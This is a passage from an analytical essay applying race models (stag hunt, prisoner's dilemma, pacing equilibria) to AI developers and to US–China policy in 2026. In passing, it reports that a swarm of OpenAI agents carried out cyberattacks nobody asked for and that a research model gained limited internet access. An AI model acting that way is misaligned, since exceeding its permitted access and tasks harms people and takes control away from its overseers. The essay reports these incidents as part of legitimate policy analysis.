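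The result is fragile. If *L* is −5, the stag hunt extends from 10 percent to about 43 percent, so in this version fear of losing does affect the type of game. Also, a winner with a decisive advantage would probably shut down the loser's project, which would bring back the original model.

### After the race has started

Tan starts from similar assumptions and concludes that making the catastrophe worse does nothing to deter a race. In Tan's model, the first player to deploy incurs a cost and wins the prize if the system works. If it fails, leader and follower suffer equally. The expected loss from catastrophe is therefore the same in both positions and cancels out when a player compares them.

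Suppose the leader loses 1 by deploying, the system has an 80 percent chance of working, each side loses 9 in a catastrophe, and the follower gets none of the prize. Leading is better than following once the prize is worth more than 1.25, but the leader expects a net gain only if the prize is worth more than 3.5. In the range between these values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If the loss from a catastrophe rises to 90, the lower limit stays at 1.25 and the upper limit rises to 23.75.

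In the simpler model, *D* also cancels if the rival is sure to build, and a player gains (1 − *q*)(*W* − *L*)/2 by building too. The value of *D* matters only if the rival might hold back. Tan assumes that the rival won't, so the players choose between leading and following and don't consider a world in which neither deploys.

Tan contrasts this with earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who model the choice before a race begins. They find that mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. The two results are compatible, because in a stag hunt a hunter who is sure that the others have left will chase the hare even if he prefers the stag. Tan's result is a good reason to doubt that fear will make players drop out one at a time, but it doesn't rule out an agreement to stop together.

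Tan proposes eliminating the suicide region by making developers liable for harm or by sharing the prize. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 9, the region disappears if the follower is guaranteed about 39 percent of the prize.

### Choosing a speed

Laboratories already in business mostly choose how fast to go, and going a little faster can benefit a laboratory even when the total risk is high. Suppose speeding up raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point and the laboratory's own chance of winning by ten points. If winning is worth 1 (*W*), losing −1 (*L*) and catastrophe −9 (*D*), the added risk lowers its expected payoff by about 0.09, and the better chance of winning raises it by 0.20. If its rival also speeds up, their chances of winning return to what they were, and the combined added risk leaves each about 0.18 worse off.

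That is a prisoner's dilemma. The same two laboratories could be in a stag hunt over whether to build superintelligence at all, if both put the risk well above 10 percent. Some of the dispute over which game describes AI comes from treating these two decisions as one.

In Gan's model, three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to spend on capability research during a "takeoff period". This period starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at one laboratory destroys the value of all three, but each laboratory counts only its own share of that loss. Arriving early also improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize.

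| | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| One holds back and the others adjust | Differs between laboratories | 57% |
| All three choose freely, but speed wins no prize | 55 months | 12% |
| All three follow the common rule that is best for them | 69 months | 6% |

In the second row, one laboratory cuts its research from 50 percent of its computing power to 0.06 percent, the level the common rule would set. Its rivals cut theirs only to 35 percent. This achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that the rule would bring. A voluntary promise by all three to follow the rule would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

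Gan's figures illustrate a scenario. The 18 months and the 75 percent risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition to make racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, so the model doesn't measure how strong competition really is. If the risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent.

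In Gan's model, each laboratory picks one speed and keeps it, so none can respond if another speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a company that gets ahead of it exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low enough, the companies can't sustain a safe pace. If it is high enough, permanent racing is not an equilibrium in strategies based only on the current position, because a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels of risk, there are two equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Either both companies race or both keep pace with safety research.

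In one example from the middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start, a loss of about 1.5 percent. If both companies start level and keep pace with safety, each gets 0.40. The reward for mutual restraint is much larger than the cost of a failed attempt, but neither company can get that reward alone.

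This cooperation depends on each company seeing what the other has built. Companies have unreleased models, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before progress becomes visible. During the delay, a company can build a lead without provoking a response. With the payoffs from their example and a constant risk of disaster whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, companies can't sustain pacing if the delay is longer than about 55 percent of the average time a race would take to end in disaster. At higher levels of risk, they can sustain it however long the delay is.

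Gan considers the opposite extreme, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule without anyone enforcing it. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and whatever they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

### An accord that leaves speed free

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, together with the heads of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is supposed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and have an internal team check that the controls work,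 with further oversight from an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model each company gains as much by speeding up as it did before. Extra safety work would lower the risk, but the companies would offset part of this reduction by racing faster. If all of them raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power, they would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on capability research, it would fall to about 4 percent.

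Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work, or that they might also help by letting rivals learn sooner about progress a company has kept to itself. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that learning sooner would make pacing easier to sustain, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find.

### What the companies did

The companies' signatures on an accord that sets no penalties are weak evidence of what they want, and their conduct is only somewhat better evidence. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his two essays on the subject, that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for.

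Amodei proposed three steps. Anthropic took the first on its own by promising outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The second, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and the third, coordination with authoritarian governments, both require others to act. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support for pacing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also lists OpenAI as wanting to pace.

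Players in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma would welcome limits that bind everyone, because they prefer mutual restraint to a race. Established companies may have another motive, since critics warn that government intervention could protect their profits. Companies' support for a common rule therefore does not show which game they are playing. If sincere, it is evidence against their simply preferring a race to mutual restraint.

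Anthropic then made a larger sacrifice. On November 30, Amodei revealed that the company had delayed training its next model (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay was for six weeks or more, from November to January, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026). Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

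Neither simple game predicts Anthropic's delay, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would not slow down alone, and neither would a stag hunter that expected its rivals to keep going. Anthropic may think the risk is high enough to justify slowing down whatever the others do, as in Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case. Or the delay may have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

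The delay also had private benefits. A company loses its lead if its model weights are stolen, so better security is worth paying for even if the company cares only about winning. A reputation for caution also helps with hiring. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down.

By Kydd's standard, a gesture proves good faith only if a less trustworthy player would lose too much by copying it. A six-week delay with these benefits probably doesn't meet that standard. Suppose an observer thinks Anthropic is equally likely to have stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma preferences, and that 60 percent of the first kind of company and 40 percent of the second would have delayed. After the announcement, the observer should be 60 percent sure that Anthropic has stag hunt preferences, up from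 50 percent.

OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence, because a company that has just found a flaw in its containment has good reason to stop and fix it, whatever its rivals are doing. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

### Slowing down or stopping

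Amodei's stated views are better evidence than the delay of what Anthropic would do if others cooperated. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. But he also wants legislation that includes speed limits.

These positions are consistent if cooperation means building slowly. Suppose that *L* is 0, because even the loser shares in new medicines and economic growth, and that building slowly together would cut the risk from 20 to 2 percent. Building slowly is then worth 0.31 to each player, compared with 0 if nobody builds and −1.40 if both race. A player who raced while the other went slowly would get −1.00, even if certain to finish first. Such players would reject a ban on superintelligence, but they would be in a stag hunt over whether to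 build it slowly.

Lifland doubts that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk that small. He thinks this would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. The United States would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Pausing first resembles the opening move of a trustworthy state in Kydd's two-round game. The pause is riskier if China can catch up in secret during the talks.

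### What Trump and Xi agreed

The American and Chinese governments have revealed even less about their preferences than the companies have. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two presidents agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for discussing AI safety. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work, and that Washington was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies at the same time.

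The pledge covers how armies use AI, so both countries could keep it and still develop AI as fast as they can. The safety channel may be more useful. A government could use it to explain an accident that its rival might otherwise mistake for an attack, and that would help whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

That same month, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's call is weak evidence of stag hunt preferences, since every government wants its rival to hold back. China also has less to lose from a general slowdown while it is behind, and Amodei estimates that American models are usually no more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

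Trump's refusal is just as ambiguous. He may want to win whatever China does, or think a catastrophe too unlikely to justify restraint. Or he may prefer mutual restraint but doubt that China would keep its word. Better verification could change his mind only in the last case, unless it came with a way to punish cheating.
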